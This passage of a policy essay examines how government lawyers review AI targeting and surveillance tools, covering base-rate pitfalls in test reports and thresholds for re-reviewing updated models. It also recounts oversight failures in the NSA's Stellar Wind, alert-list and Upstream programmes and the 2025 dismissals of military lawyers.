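| Is this a weapon system or part of one? | System description; any written finding under Directive 3000.09 | Whether anything can fire without a new human decision |
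| May DOD use this data for this purpose? | List of data sources, with the authority for each | Americans' data; limits on reuse |
| What did the labellers count as hostile? | Labelling instructions | Differences from the rules of engagement |
| How bad did engineers consider each kind of error? | Design record; alert threshold | Who chose the numbers, and whether a commander agreed |
| How often is the tool wrong? | Test report | Results for each place and type of vehicle |
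| What will the officer see, and for how long? | Operating procedures; training material | Evidence besides the score; time to reject a nomination |
| Can anyone reconstruct a nomination later? | Logging plan; contract | Model version, image and threshold |
| What happens when the model changes? | Update plan | Who decides whether to call the lawyers |

The defence act for 2026 may help with the test report. It requires DOD to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a research organisation. But even an accurate test report can mislead a lawyer who reads only its headline figure. Suppose a test used 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile. The tool caught 90 of the hostile ones and wrongly flagged 9 of the 900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 99 nominations, or 91%, were right. In the field, it watches a road that carries 5,000 harmless vehicles and 10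 hostile ones in a week. With the same error rates, it will nominate 9 hostile vehicles and 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its nominations will be right.

The difference matters legally because, since 2023, the *Law of War Manual* has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available indicates otherwise. A nomination from a tool that is right 91% of the time is a fair start towards rebutting that presumption. If the tool is right 15% of the time, its nomination is a reason to look more closely at a vehicle, and the lawyer should probably insist that the screen not label the vehicle a "target".

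The lawyer cannot learn everything from documents, such as why the software nominated a particular van. Training material may include instructions to question the software, but the lawyer cannot tell from it whether officers will do so at the end of a night shift, after agreeing with the previous thirty nominations. Someone could get some idea by planting false nominations in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. The lawyer also cannot tell from a file whether the commander would have ordered the same strike without the tool, or whether faster nominations will lead the unit to strike more people, though that last question is arguably not a legal one.

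### When an updated model needs a new review

A lawyer approves a particular version of a system, which engineers may replace within weeks. The directive sets separate conditions for retesting, legal review and senior approval. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check any further change to its software to make sure critical safety features still work. The services must arrange a legal review when they intend to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The senior officials need to approve an autonomous weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ", so that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

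"Substantially" is a reasonable legal standard, but it needs to be accompanied by numbers. Imagine that 250 of the 5,000 harmless vehicles are delivery vans. The old version wrongly nominated 50 vehicles, 5 of them vans. The new one wrongly nominates 40, 25 of them vans. The overall error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, so the engineers may well call the new version an improvement and see no reason to tell a lawyer, even though the error rate for drivers of delivery vans has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

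The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms to correct unintended behaviour. This makes frequent changes more likely, and lawyers cannot repeat the whole review each time. They could agree in advance on limits beyond which a new review is needed. An approval might lapse if the error rate for any type of vehicle rose by more than a set amount, if the unit moved to a new region, or if anyone lowered the alert threshold. Engineers could then release most updates without waiting, and the lawyers would review the few that exceeded a limit. For a tool outside the directive, an agency would have to adopt such limits voluntarily or accept them in a contract.

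### Whose lawyers they are

The officials whom government lawyers serve decide what to ask and how to describe the facts. A lawyer told that a tool "supports" analysts will give different advice from one told that analysts accept 98% of its suggestions. Hathaway considers this a structural problem because, with courts and Congress mostly absent, the only people interpreting the law are lawyers for the officials it is meant to restrain. She does not doubt the lawyers' ability or their devotion to the law. She thinks her argument applies most to the use of force and less to surveillance of Americans, where courts and Congress still have a significant role.

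Clients can also choose which lawyer's advice to follow. In 2011 DOD's general counsel and the acting head of OLC both thought the air campaign over Libya amounted to "hostilities", which would have required Congress's approval to continue past 60 days. The White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser disagreed. President Obama sided with them, and the campaign continued.

Secrecy makes poor legal reasoning hard to correct. OLC's surveillance opinions of 2001 are the best-known case. Hathaway suggests that Congress should create its own counterpart to OLC, and that its committees should be able to demand a legal explanation of what the executive has done. Such a demand would be useful for AI even if the answer were classified, because an agency would have to give a reason for its legal position, such as why its targeting software was not part of a weapon system.

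### The dismissals of 2025

On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was seeking new Judge Advocates General for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The heads of the Army and Air Force legal corps lost their posts. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. He also complained that a small, insular group of officers had in effect chosen its own successors.

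In 2004 Congress made it unlawful for DOD officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of these senior officers or of judge advocates in the field. The removals may still have been lawful, because dismissing a lawyer is different from dictating the lawyer's opinion. An elected president's team may also fairly want senior lawyers it trusts, and lawyers can be needlessly cautious. But the removals gave every other military lawyer reason to think that a reputation for objecting might lead to dismissal.

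Later changes went in the same direction. In March 2025 Hegseth's personal lawyer, Tim Parlatore, became a Navy judge advocate, assigned to help overhaul the legal corps' training, according to the *Guardian*. In September Hegseth approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. This was meant to reduce a large backlog of immigration cases, but it left fewer military lawyers for other work.

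The president also tightened control of legal opinions in general. An executive order of 18 February 2025 forbids executive branch employees to present an interpretation of the law as the government's position if it contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's. The administration argues that officials should answer to the president whom voters elected. A judge advocate can still warn a commander in private, but there is little point in doing so once OLC has issued an opinion on the Attorney General's behalf.

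A dispute about strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs suggests how this can work. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the command responsible considered the strikes unlawful, and that more senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled him. DOD denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. OLC's opinion supporting the strikes was classified, so the public could not compare it with the lawyer's reported view.

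### Lawful but unwise

Even a fully independent lawyer may be answering too narrow a question. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011, made this criticism of the NSA in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). By "intelligence legalism" she means a system in which the important limits on spying are law, a court enforces some of them, and lawyers have great influence. She accepts that this does some good, but argues that the law leaves much surveillance unregulated and that officials tend to stop asking whether they should do something once they have established that it is legal.

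AI seems likely to make this worse, because so little law deals with it specifically. For the tool that wrongly flags speakers of a minority dialect six times as often as others, a lawyer might correctly advise that nobody had broken a rule. If the meeting ends there, no one has considered whether what the tool finds justifies 600 mistaken suspicions.

Defenders of the lawyers can reply that legal rules are the ones secretive agencies take seriously, and that a vaguer duty to be wise would be easy to ignore. The American Bar Association's model rules also allow lawyers to raise moral, social and political considerations along with legal ones, and many general counsels do. Schlanger wants to supplement the law with officials inside the agencies whose job is to argue for civil liberties. The NSA appointed its first civil liberties and privacy officer in 2014. Such officials can raise the question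 that the lawyers leave out, but they usually have less power to delay a programme.

Deeks wants lawyers involved earlier, so that they can advise on whether to use machine learning at all for a given purpose, and on which data and parameters to use or avoid. Before training starts, the agency can easily leave out a doubtful dataset or add examples of the minority dialect. Once it has spent two years and a large budget, a lawyer who objects is asking it to start over. But lawyers who helped design a system may find it harder to judge it impartially. A second lawyer could do the final review, at least in an agency with enough lawyers who hold the right clearances.

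Her other proposal is an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI, modelled on those that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. Those reviews included officials from outside the agency that wanted to act, and they could set limits stricter than the law. Obama's 2013 rules for drone strikes away from active war zones required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt, which the law of war does not. Such a process would answer Schlanger fairly well, since someone would have to ask whether a lawful system is a good idea, but it would not answer Hathaway, because all the reviewers would still work for the president. It would also last only as long as presidents wanted it. President Trump loosened Obama's rules in 2017, and Biden tightened them again in 2022.

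Such a process would slow adoption, which makes it awkward to propose while NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the best models "without delay". Limiting it to a few dangerous uses would reduce the delay, but someone would have to decide which uses those were. If each agency decided for its own tools, a lawyer could keep other agencies from reviewing a system by describing it as ordinary analysis.

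## The secret surveillance programme of 2001 to 2007

Lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers all dealt with the same secret programme between 2001 and 2007, and the government has since declassified much of its history. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without a court order. The agency could intercept calls and emails if it had probable cause to believe that a participant was engaged in international terrorism. It could also collect huge quantities of metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from the FISC for this kind of surveillance. The programme was code-named Stellar Wind, and officials now call it the President's Surveillance Program. Bush renewed it, usually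 every month or two, until the last part moved under the court's supervision in January 2007.

The main source is a joint report by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009). At first the government published only a short version, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). It released the longer volumes, with many passages blacked out, in April 2015, after the *New York Times* sued for them. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but several of the most important witnesses declined or did not reply, including John Yoo, who wrote the first legal opinions, and David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney. The report therefore relies heavily on people who came to object to the programme, though notes that some of them made at the time support its account.

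### Whom the White House admitted

The programme was compartmented: the NSA's director could admit the people who ran it, but lawyers, judges and inspectors general needed the White House's approval. In practice, that meant persuading Addington and the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. Hundreds of operational staff gained access in the first two years. Only five Justice Department officials outside the FBI gained access over roughly the same period, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

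| Admitted | Who | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | The NSA's general counsel | Oversee how the NSA carried out the president's order |
| 4 October 2001 | John Ashcroft, Attorney General | Certify the programme as lawful |
| October 2001 | John Yoo, a deputy in the OLC | Write the legal opinions, alone |
| 25 October 2001 | Leaders of the two intelligence committees | Hear briefings and ask questions |
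| Late 2001 or January 2002 | James Baker, head of the office that prepared FISA applications | Track the programme's information in those applications |
| 31 January 2002 | The FISC's presiding judge | Know about the programme, but not rule on it |
| August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general | Audit compliance with the president's order |
| May 2003 | Patrick Philbin, Justice Department | Review Yoo's opinions |
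| 17 November 2003 | Jack Goldsmith, the OLC's new head | Replace Yoo's opinions |
| 17 February 2004 | James Comey, deputy attorney general | Take the department's objections to the White House |
| Mid-2004 | The first lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions | Consider what evidence defendants should have received |
| January 2006 | The remaining FISC judges | Handle cases that involved the programme |
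| 2006 | Staff of the Justice Department's inspector general | Investigate the department's part in it |

Baker was admitted to the programme after he happened to notice strange, unattributed wording in a FISA application. Ashcroft asked the White House to admit Larry Thompson, his deputy at the time, and his chief of staff, but it admitted neither. Thompson was one of only two officials who could approve FISA applications, so he could sign one without knowing that some of its information came from a programme outside FISA.

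### One lawyer's opinions

Addington drafted the first authorisation. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told investigators that neither his own lawyers nor the Justice Department helped draft it. Ashcroft certified the document on the day he learned of the programme. The law did not require his signature, but Gonzales thought it would reassure the NSA and be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever examined the programme.

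Yoo's first opinion on the programme itself came four weeks later, on 2 November. He accepted that the president's order was "in tension" with FISA but argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches to protect national security. He did not mention FISA's wartime section, which lets the president conduct surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war. He also left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Congress had not formally declared war in 2001, so the 15-day rule might not have settled the matter, but an opinion on wartime surveillance should have discussed it.

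Normally two OLC deputies review an opinion before the head of the office approves it. Yoo was himself a deputy, and his superior, Jay Bybee, did not know the programme existed. The NSA's lawyers could have checked the facts, but the White House would not let them read the opinions. When the NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked for a copy, Addington refused and read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure telephone. Addington also angrily refused the NSA's inspector general in late 2003, according to Goldsmith.

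The NSA's lawyers had concluded for themselves that the programme was lawful. They told the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) that they wrote no formal opinion, partly because the Attorney General had already certified the programme. That certification rested on Yoo's advice. Investigators found no sign that Yoo had coordinated his legal analysis with the NSA, so each set of lawyers was relying to some extent on work the other had not done.

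### What the NSA's inspector general could check

The NSA's inspector general learned of the programme ten months after it began. The agency's general counsel recalled that the president would not allow the inspector general to be told earlier. Hayden thought it inappropriate to brief the inspector general while nobody knew how long the programme would last. By August 2002 he wanted regular oversight, and he had to "make a case" for it to the White House.

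After that, the office carried out ten reviews of the NSA's controls and three investigations of specific incidents. In 2005 it compared the telephone numbers and other identifiers that managers had approved for interception inside the country with those the NSA was actually intercepting. It found some that staff had failed to remove, some that they had never added and some that they had mistyped. A sample the following year indicated, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the domestic identifiers had a link to al-Qaeda, its associates or other international terrorist threats inside the country. The office found no intentional misuse.

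These checks could catch mistakes that no lawyer in Washington would have noticed. But the inspector general's office took its criteria from the president's order, and the NSA could have followed that order perfectly and still broken FISA. The inspector general was not allowed to read the legal opinions arguing that the NSA had not broken FISA, which made it harder for the one independent office with access to the programme to compare the legal argument with the NSA's practice.

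### The complaint about Trailblazer

A month after the NSA's inspector general gained access, four people took a different complaint to the DOD inspector general. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis had retired from the NSA in October 2001, and Diane Roark had overseen the agency on the staff of the House intelligence committee. They alleged that the NSA was wasting money on Trailblazer, a large project to have contractors build a system for analysing internet traffic. They preferred ThinThread, a much cheaper system that Binney and his colleagues had developed inside the agency. They said it also encrypted the identities of Americans until the government had legal grounds to reveal them. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, did not sign the complaint but gave the auditors much of their evidence.

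The audit took more than two years. Its December 2004 report broadly supported the criticism that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently. It also recorded that staff feared reprisals for speaking to the auditors. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most accounts. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but the project was also late and over budget. The public could not read the report until 2011, and then only with heavy deletions.

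Binney's more serious concern was his belief that the NSA had taken part of ThinThread, removed the privacy protections and used it on Americans' communications. But the complaint was mainly about waste, so the auditors examined costs and technical requirements. There is no public evidence that they looked into the surveillance or had access to the programme.

Drake says that he also raised the surveillance with an NSA lawyer, Vito Potenza, in the autumn of 2001 and learned only that the White House had approved it. Potenza later told the PBS programme *Frontline* that he would have sent away anyone who brought him such a concern without access to the programme. This was a natural way to protect a compartment, but it also meant that someone without access who had correctly guessed what the programme did could not get a lawyer to discuss it.

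### The dispute of March 2004

The lawyers' review began after Yoo left in May 2003 and the White House chose Philbin to advise Ashcroft on each renewal. Philbin had practised telecommunications law, and he visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the programme worked. He found that Yoo had described some of the collection wrongly, and decided he needed to "build from the ground up". Goldsmith, who joined him in November, thought 99 lawyers out of 100 would have relied on the existing opinions.

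In December they warned Addington and Gonzales of their doubts. Ashcroft still certified the programme that month and again in January on the advice of Goldsmith, who did not yet think it was illegal. Comey later explained that the lawyers were applying a weaker test than usual. The OLC looks for the best reading of the law when an agency proposes something new, but for a programme already in operation it asked only whether there were reasonable arguments for continuing.

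By early March they had found such arguments for most of the programme, but not all of it. The disputed part is blacked out in the declassified volumes, but a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, identifies it as the bulk collection of internet metadata.

On 4 March Comey and Ashcroft agreed over lunch that there were legal problems. Three hours later Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and Comey took over his powers. On 9 March Cheney warned Comey that he would risk "thousands" of lives if he did not give way. The next day the White House briefed congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales recalled that those at the briefing agreed the programme should continue. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside in intensive care to ask for his signature. Ashcroft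 set out his objections and told them that Comey was now the Attorney General.

Bush renewed the programme on 11 March with a certification from Gonzales instead. Comey, Goldsmith, FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials considered resigning. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush on 12 March, and he told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal problems. A week later, Bush changed the programme.

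Goldsmith finished a 108-page opinion on 6 May. In it, he justified the remaining surveillance mainly by citing Congress's 2001 authorisation to use military force, which he read as permitting the interception of al-Qaeda's communications. In July a FISC judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the bulk collection of internet metadata under FISA. She required the NSA to keep an audit log of each search, among other conditions. Officials generally agreed that she had given them all the collection authority they wanted.

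### Thomas Tamm's telephone call

Thomas Tamm learned of the programme because it was interfering with his colleagues' work. He was a lawyer in Baker's office, where only Baker had access to the programme until March 2004. To keep the programme's information out of FISA applications, or at least to tell the presiding judge about it, Baker had to ask his lawyers to list their sources and sometimes rewrite applications without explaining why. He told them they did not have to sign anything that made them uncomfortable.

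Tamm concluded that the government was hiding something unlawful. He approached a former colleague on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who would not discuss it, and in spring 2004 he called Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* from a public telephone. He told Lichtblau that some cases went through an unusual secret process, but he knew few details. The *Times* relied on nearly a dozen current and former officials for its story. It held the story for more than a year after the administration argued, in meetings that included CIA officials, that publishing it would damage national security.

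The *Times* story appeared on 16 December 2005, and Bush confirmed part of it the next day. Within weeks the other FISC judges learned of the programme. In May 2006 the government put the bulk collection of telephone metadata under the court's authority too. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI found that the timing of this move was "driven primarily by external events", meaning the *Times* story and another that officials expected in *USA Today*. The internal legal dispute, which had ended two years earlier, had not led the government to move that collection to the court.

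The leak was also a limited check. Bush confirmed only the interception of international communications, so the public at first debated a narrower programme than the real one. The leak set off a criminal investigation that reached people who had used official channels. In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of all four people who had complained about Trailblazer. They searched Tamm's home in August and Drake's in November.

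Prosecutors charged nobody over the *Times* story, including Tamm, though a court in Washington publicly censured him in 2016 for revealing a client's secrets. Drake had spoken to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about mismanagement at the NSA, and says he shared only unclassified information. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. His lawyers argued that he had kept some of the material in connection with the DOD audit. The government dropped all ten counts just before the trial in June 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor offence of misusing a government computer. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service.

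John Crane, a former senior official in the DOD inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had improperly passed information about the complainants to the Justice Department and destroyed records that might have helped Drake's defence. If he was right, the office helped prosecutors find witnesses it was supposed to protect. Even without that allegation, an NSA employee watching the case could reasonably conclude that cooperating with an auditor was dangerous.

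### The ethics investigators of 2006

In early 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers for misconduct, opened an inquiry into their role in the programme. It closed the inquiry that spring because its staff could not get clearances. Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told the Senate in July that the president had made the decision to deny them. Later that year the government gave staff of the department's inspector general access to the programme. The Office of Professional Responsibility got its clearances only in November 2007, after Gonzales had left, and it still had not finished its inquiry when the joint report came out.

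The refusal left nobody well placed to judge whether Yoo's work met a lawyer's professional standards. The NSA's inspector general could find a mistyped telephone number, but had no authority to decide that question. With the ethics office excluded, the officials whose legal advice was in dispute did not have to account for it while they were still in government.

Congress ordered the joint review in July 2008, 18 months after the programme had ended in its original form. By then the inspectors general could not change how the NSA ran it, but they could still identify unresolved problems. One was that prosecutors might have unknowingly withheld evidence from defendants in terrorism cases, because no prosecutor had access to the programme until mid-2004. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider re-examining past cases.

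### Secrecy or technical difficulty

The technology was hard to understand, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that this partly explained Yoo's errors. Even Philbin and Goldsmith at first thought that one of the NSA's activities was broader than it was. They corrected this mistake within months by visiting the agency and asking, because someone there knew what the NSA was collecting. Goldsmith believed that the NSA would have noticed much sooner that Yoo's description did not match its practice if it had been able to read the opinions.

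Yoo's other mistakes had nothing to do with technology. Any colleague who knew FISA could have pointed out the 15-day rule. Secrecy therefore seems to be the main reason the errors went uncorrected, because it kept out people who could have corrected the legal ones and separated the lawyers from the engineers who could have corrected the factual ones. With a machine-learning model, even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular output.

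Admitting more lawyers to Stellar Wind would not have guaranteed a sound legal opinion. The CIA's interrogation programme was also highly compartmented, and at least three OLC lawyers, including Bybee and Philbin, worked on its legal basis. Goldsmith still had to withdraw the programme's best-known opinion, on torture, in June 2004. The White House could evidently have admitted more lawyers to Stellar Wind without abandoning secrecy, but to make a sound opinion more likely, those lawyers would also have had to be willing to disagree.

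Secrecy also made it harder to tell whether the surveillance was useful. The FBI passed the NSA's leads to its field offices without explaining where they came from, and some agents complained that the leads were too vague. In early 2006 the FBI studied a sample of leads from the programme's first four years and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or leading to a suspect's deportation. A second study, of leads from email metadata, found none that had. Mueller replied that a low success rate did not make the programme worthless, because the FBI had to follow every lead to prevent attacks. The CIA kept no systematic record of what the programme had contributed, so the agency's inspector general could not conclude whether it had been useful.

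### Whether the programme corrected itself

Defenders of internal review can cite March 2004, when lawyers the president had appointed told him that part of a programme he considered vital was unlawful, and he changed it within a week of hearing their objections. The lawyers achieved this without a lawsuit or a leak. Goldsmith argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that checks inside and outside the executive branch had constrained counterterrorism policy more than critics recognised. The Justice Department's inspector general praised the officials who resisted for acting "courageously". Hayden emphasised that he and his successor had given 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and that nobody at these briefings had suggested stopping the programme.

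This was a real correction, and it is hard to think of another check that could have made it so quickly once the dispute reached the president. But by then Ashcroft had certified the programme about 20 times on the basis of Yoo's advice. The review also depended heavily on chance. The White House had wanted Yoo to become head of the OLC in 2003. If Ashcroft had not blocked the appointment, Yoo might well have got the job, and Philbin would have had to persuade him that his own advice was wrong.

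The reviewers' success was also limited. They stopped one kind of collection for about four months and wrote a better legal argument for continuing to intercept international communications without a warrant. Defenders could fairly answer that a lawyer's job is to give a programme a lawful basis, not to end it. But even these limited changes required a threat of mass resignation. Bush seemed surprised by the objections when Comey raised them on 12 March, and Comey had to tell him that the president's staff had known about them "for weeks".

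## Surveillance systems that their own overseers misunderstood

In March 2004 the lawyers knew roughly what the NSA was doing and disagreed with the White House about whether it was legal. A different kind of failure came to light in 2009 in the bulk collection of telephone records, which the government had put under the FISC's authority in May 2006. Every day, the NSA's software had been doing something the court had forbidden. The lawyers who reported to the court did not know this, although as far as the public record shows, nobody had lied.

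### The alert list

The court let the NSA collect call records in bulk, most of them about people under no suspicion, on the condition that analysts search the archive only with approved telephone numbers. A number counted as approved if analysts had "reasonable articulable suspicion" about it, meaning specific facts that tied it to certain terrorist groups.

The NSA also kept an "alert list". Each day its software compared incoming call records with the numbers on the list and alerted analysts to contacts between foreign and American numbers. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that the list contained 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It gave much the same description in each later report, up to December 2008.

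In fact the list included any number that interested the analysts tracking those groups. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of its 17,835 numbers, or 11%, were approved, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). When an approved number produced a match, the software automatically traced its contacts through the archive. When an unapproved number did, the software notified an analyst, who had to decide whether the number met the standard before going further. But the court had not allowed the initial comparison for unapproved numbers either. The totals in the NSA's reports were also wrong, because they came from a separate table of approved numbers.

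The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), with a declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explains how this happened. The court's order restricted access to "archived data". At the NSA, that term normally meant data in the databases that analysts search, but the alert list worked on records that had not yet reached those databases. On 25 May 2006, the day after the first order, an NSA lawyer approved procedures based on this reading. In August, another NSA lawyer, who misunderstood the process, drafted the report to the court and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main technical reviewer thought the draft was legally correct because the software never traced an unapproved number's contacts. The NSA then kept reusing the draft's description.

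The NSA read the rule in the court's order as applying only to archived records. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so this reading also let it decide when the rule applied.

Alexander listed eleven NSA employees who knew, or might have known, that the list included unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports. Many more analysts received the alerts, but he thought it unlikely that they knew how the agency had described the process to the court. So a potential whistleblower could have watched the software work every day without realising that anything was wrong.

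### Who found it, and who had missed it

Justice Department lawyers found the problem on 9 January 2009, when they asked about the alert list during a briefing at the NSA. They emailed the agency the same day to check their understanding of the answer. The NSA largely confirmed their understanding five days later, and the department told the court the next day. By then the software had been running this way for two years and eight months. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, but apparently no one had raised the alert list.

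The NSA's inspector general had come close to finding the problem. In April 2006, before the first order, the office suggested that the order spell out the alert process, but the NSA did not adopt the suggestion. That September the office judged the programme's controls adequate and, in several respects, stricter than the court required. Its auditors had concentrated on searches of the archive because officials had told them in writing that the numbers on the alert list were approved. Checking a few dozen entries would have shown that not all of them were.

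The auditors recommended that the NSA regularly compare the approved numbers with its log of the numbers searched. That check would have exposed the fault at once if the NSA had applied it to the alert list. But the auditors understood "archived data" as the NSA did, so they probably would not have thought to apply the check there.

Alexander acknowledged that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system. This is common with large systems and isn't necessarily a scandal, but it meant that nobody could vouch for everything the NSA told the court.

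Analysts did not always know which data they were searching either. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them unknowingly searched the call records, using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers. The NSA retrained them and changed the search tool so that users had to acknowledge which data they were opening. One analyst failed to install the new version. Two others then searched with 280 more unapproved numbers, apparently despite having the new version and the training.

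Given this history, Walton would not accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that the NSA had solved the problem. On 2 March 2009 he let the collection continue but barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved the search or someone's life was in imminent danger.

### The end-to-end review

Alexander had already ordered an "end-to-end" review of the system. Engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff drew a diagram of everything that happened to a call record from its arrival to its appearance in a report. They divided the system into eight main parts and 248 smaller ones, extracted 93 requirements from the court documents, and checked each part against them. The NSA (2009) reported nine new areas of concern that June.

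The NSA's compliance staff had not known that one database of call details existed, so they had never audited its use. When they did, they found no improper searches. A more serious problem was that about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to a database of search results that still contained Americans' details, which the court's order required the NSA to remove before sharing the results. The NSA had disabled the link to that database in the summer of 2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still open it. Engineers in the counterterrorism office had also built or helped to build seven of the 19 analytical tools, with limited control over later changes.

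The review mainly blamed a "basic lack of shared understanding" among the people responsible for operations, technology, law and oversight, though it found no single cause. Each group knew its own part of the system, and those who checked compliance had looked mostly at what analysts did rather than what the software did automatically.

The most important repair was a software lock that rejected any search starting from an unapproved number. Previously, the NSA had relied on analysts to be careful. The agency also improved its logs, audited samples of searches every week and began requiring analysts to pass a test before using the data. However, the lock also blocked technicians who needed to search with unapproved numbers to check whether the system was reading the records correctly. The lock did not yet stop analysts from following a chain of contacts further than the court allowed.

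The court let the NSA resume ordinary searches in September 2009. That same month the agency had to tell the court about several more instances of mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid (2014).

The NSA discovered a bigger problem in its internet metadata programme, but only after completing a similar review of it that August. Since 2004, virtually every record the programme generated had included some data that the court had not authorised the NSA to collect. Judge Kollar-Kotelly had required a log of every search when she approved the programme, but a log of who looked at a record does not show whether the NSA was allowed to collect it.

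In 2009 the NSA also appointed a director of compliance, whose office was to keep the agency's technology within the law. By 2013 more than 300 people at the agency worked on compliance, about four times as many as in 2009. An internal audit leaked by Edward Snowden counted 2,776 breaches of the rules in the year to March 2012. Critics saw lawlessness in that figure, while the NSA said it showed that the agency was catching its mistakes. The figure alone cannot settle the argument, because an agency that looks harder for breaches will find more. It is still more informative than the reports submitted to the court from 2006 to 2008, which stated that the alert list complied.

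### Messages that travelled in bundles

The next surprise concerned Upstream, the internet cable collection that Wikimedia later challenged. It operates under section 702 of FISA, a 2008 provision that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The FISC had approved Upstream on the understanding that the NSA collected individual messages to, from or about a target.

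On 2 May 2011, while seeking a renewal, the government told the court that the equipment actually collected whole "transactions". A transaction can be a single email or a bundle of messages, such as the page of emails a webmail service sends to a user's screen. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target's address, the NSA collected the whole bundle, and its equipment generally could not distinguish a bundle from a single message.

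The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) records that this collection began before the court first approved section 702 collection in 2008. A later order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2011) appears to date it from 2006. The government itself disclosed the fault, but there seems to be no public account of who first realised that the court had misunderstood what was being collected. The engineers who built the equipment presumably knew all along what it collected.

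Judge John Bates wanted to know how many Americans' messages the NSA had taken in this way. NSA staff examined a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions that Upstream had collected in the first half of 2011. About 90% were single messages. The other 5,081 were bundles, and ten of those contained at least one wholly domestic message, meaning that the sender and every recipient were in the United States. From this the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing wholly domestic messages a year.

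At first the reviewers set aside any transaction that was a single message, so their sample could not show whether those messages were domestic. When Judge Bates asked about them, the NSA replied that the proportion of domestic messages should be no higher than among the bundles. On that assumption, he calculated that there might be as many as 46,000 more domestic messages a year. This was the larger of the two figures, and it emerged only because he had asked about what the sample left out.

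Bates ruled in October that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. The NSA then agreed to separate the riskiest bundles, make analysts do extra checks before using a message from the rest, and keep Upstream data for two years instead of five. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2011) accepted these changes on 30 November.

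The NSA also promised that analysts would not search Upstream data using Americans' names or addresses. Its inspector general and compliance staff later discovered that analysts were doing so, often because they had forgotten to exclude Upstream from a search of several databases. The court did not learn how common this was until October 2016. Savage (2017), in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*, concludes that the NSA had never properly implemented the 2011 repair. In spring 2017, the agency stopped collecting messages merely because they mentioned a target, which greatly reduced the number of bundles.

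### Call records that nobody could sort

Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. After that, the telephone companies kept the data, and the NSA could obtain records connected with particular targets, as PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions* (2018) explains. The NSA still obtained more than 500 million records in 2017.

In early 2018 or shortly before, NSA analysts noticed "technical irregularities" in some of the data. The companies had sent records that the agency had no authority to receive. In June, the NSA (2018) announced that on 23 May it had begun deleting everything it had obtained under the 2015 law, because it could not separate the records it was authorized to receive from the rest. The deletion covered about three years of data, but the agency did not reveal when the errors began, and they may have been more recent.

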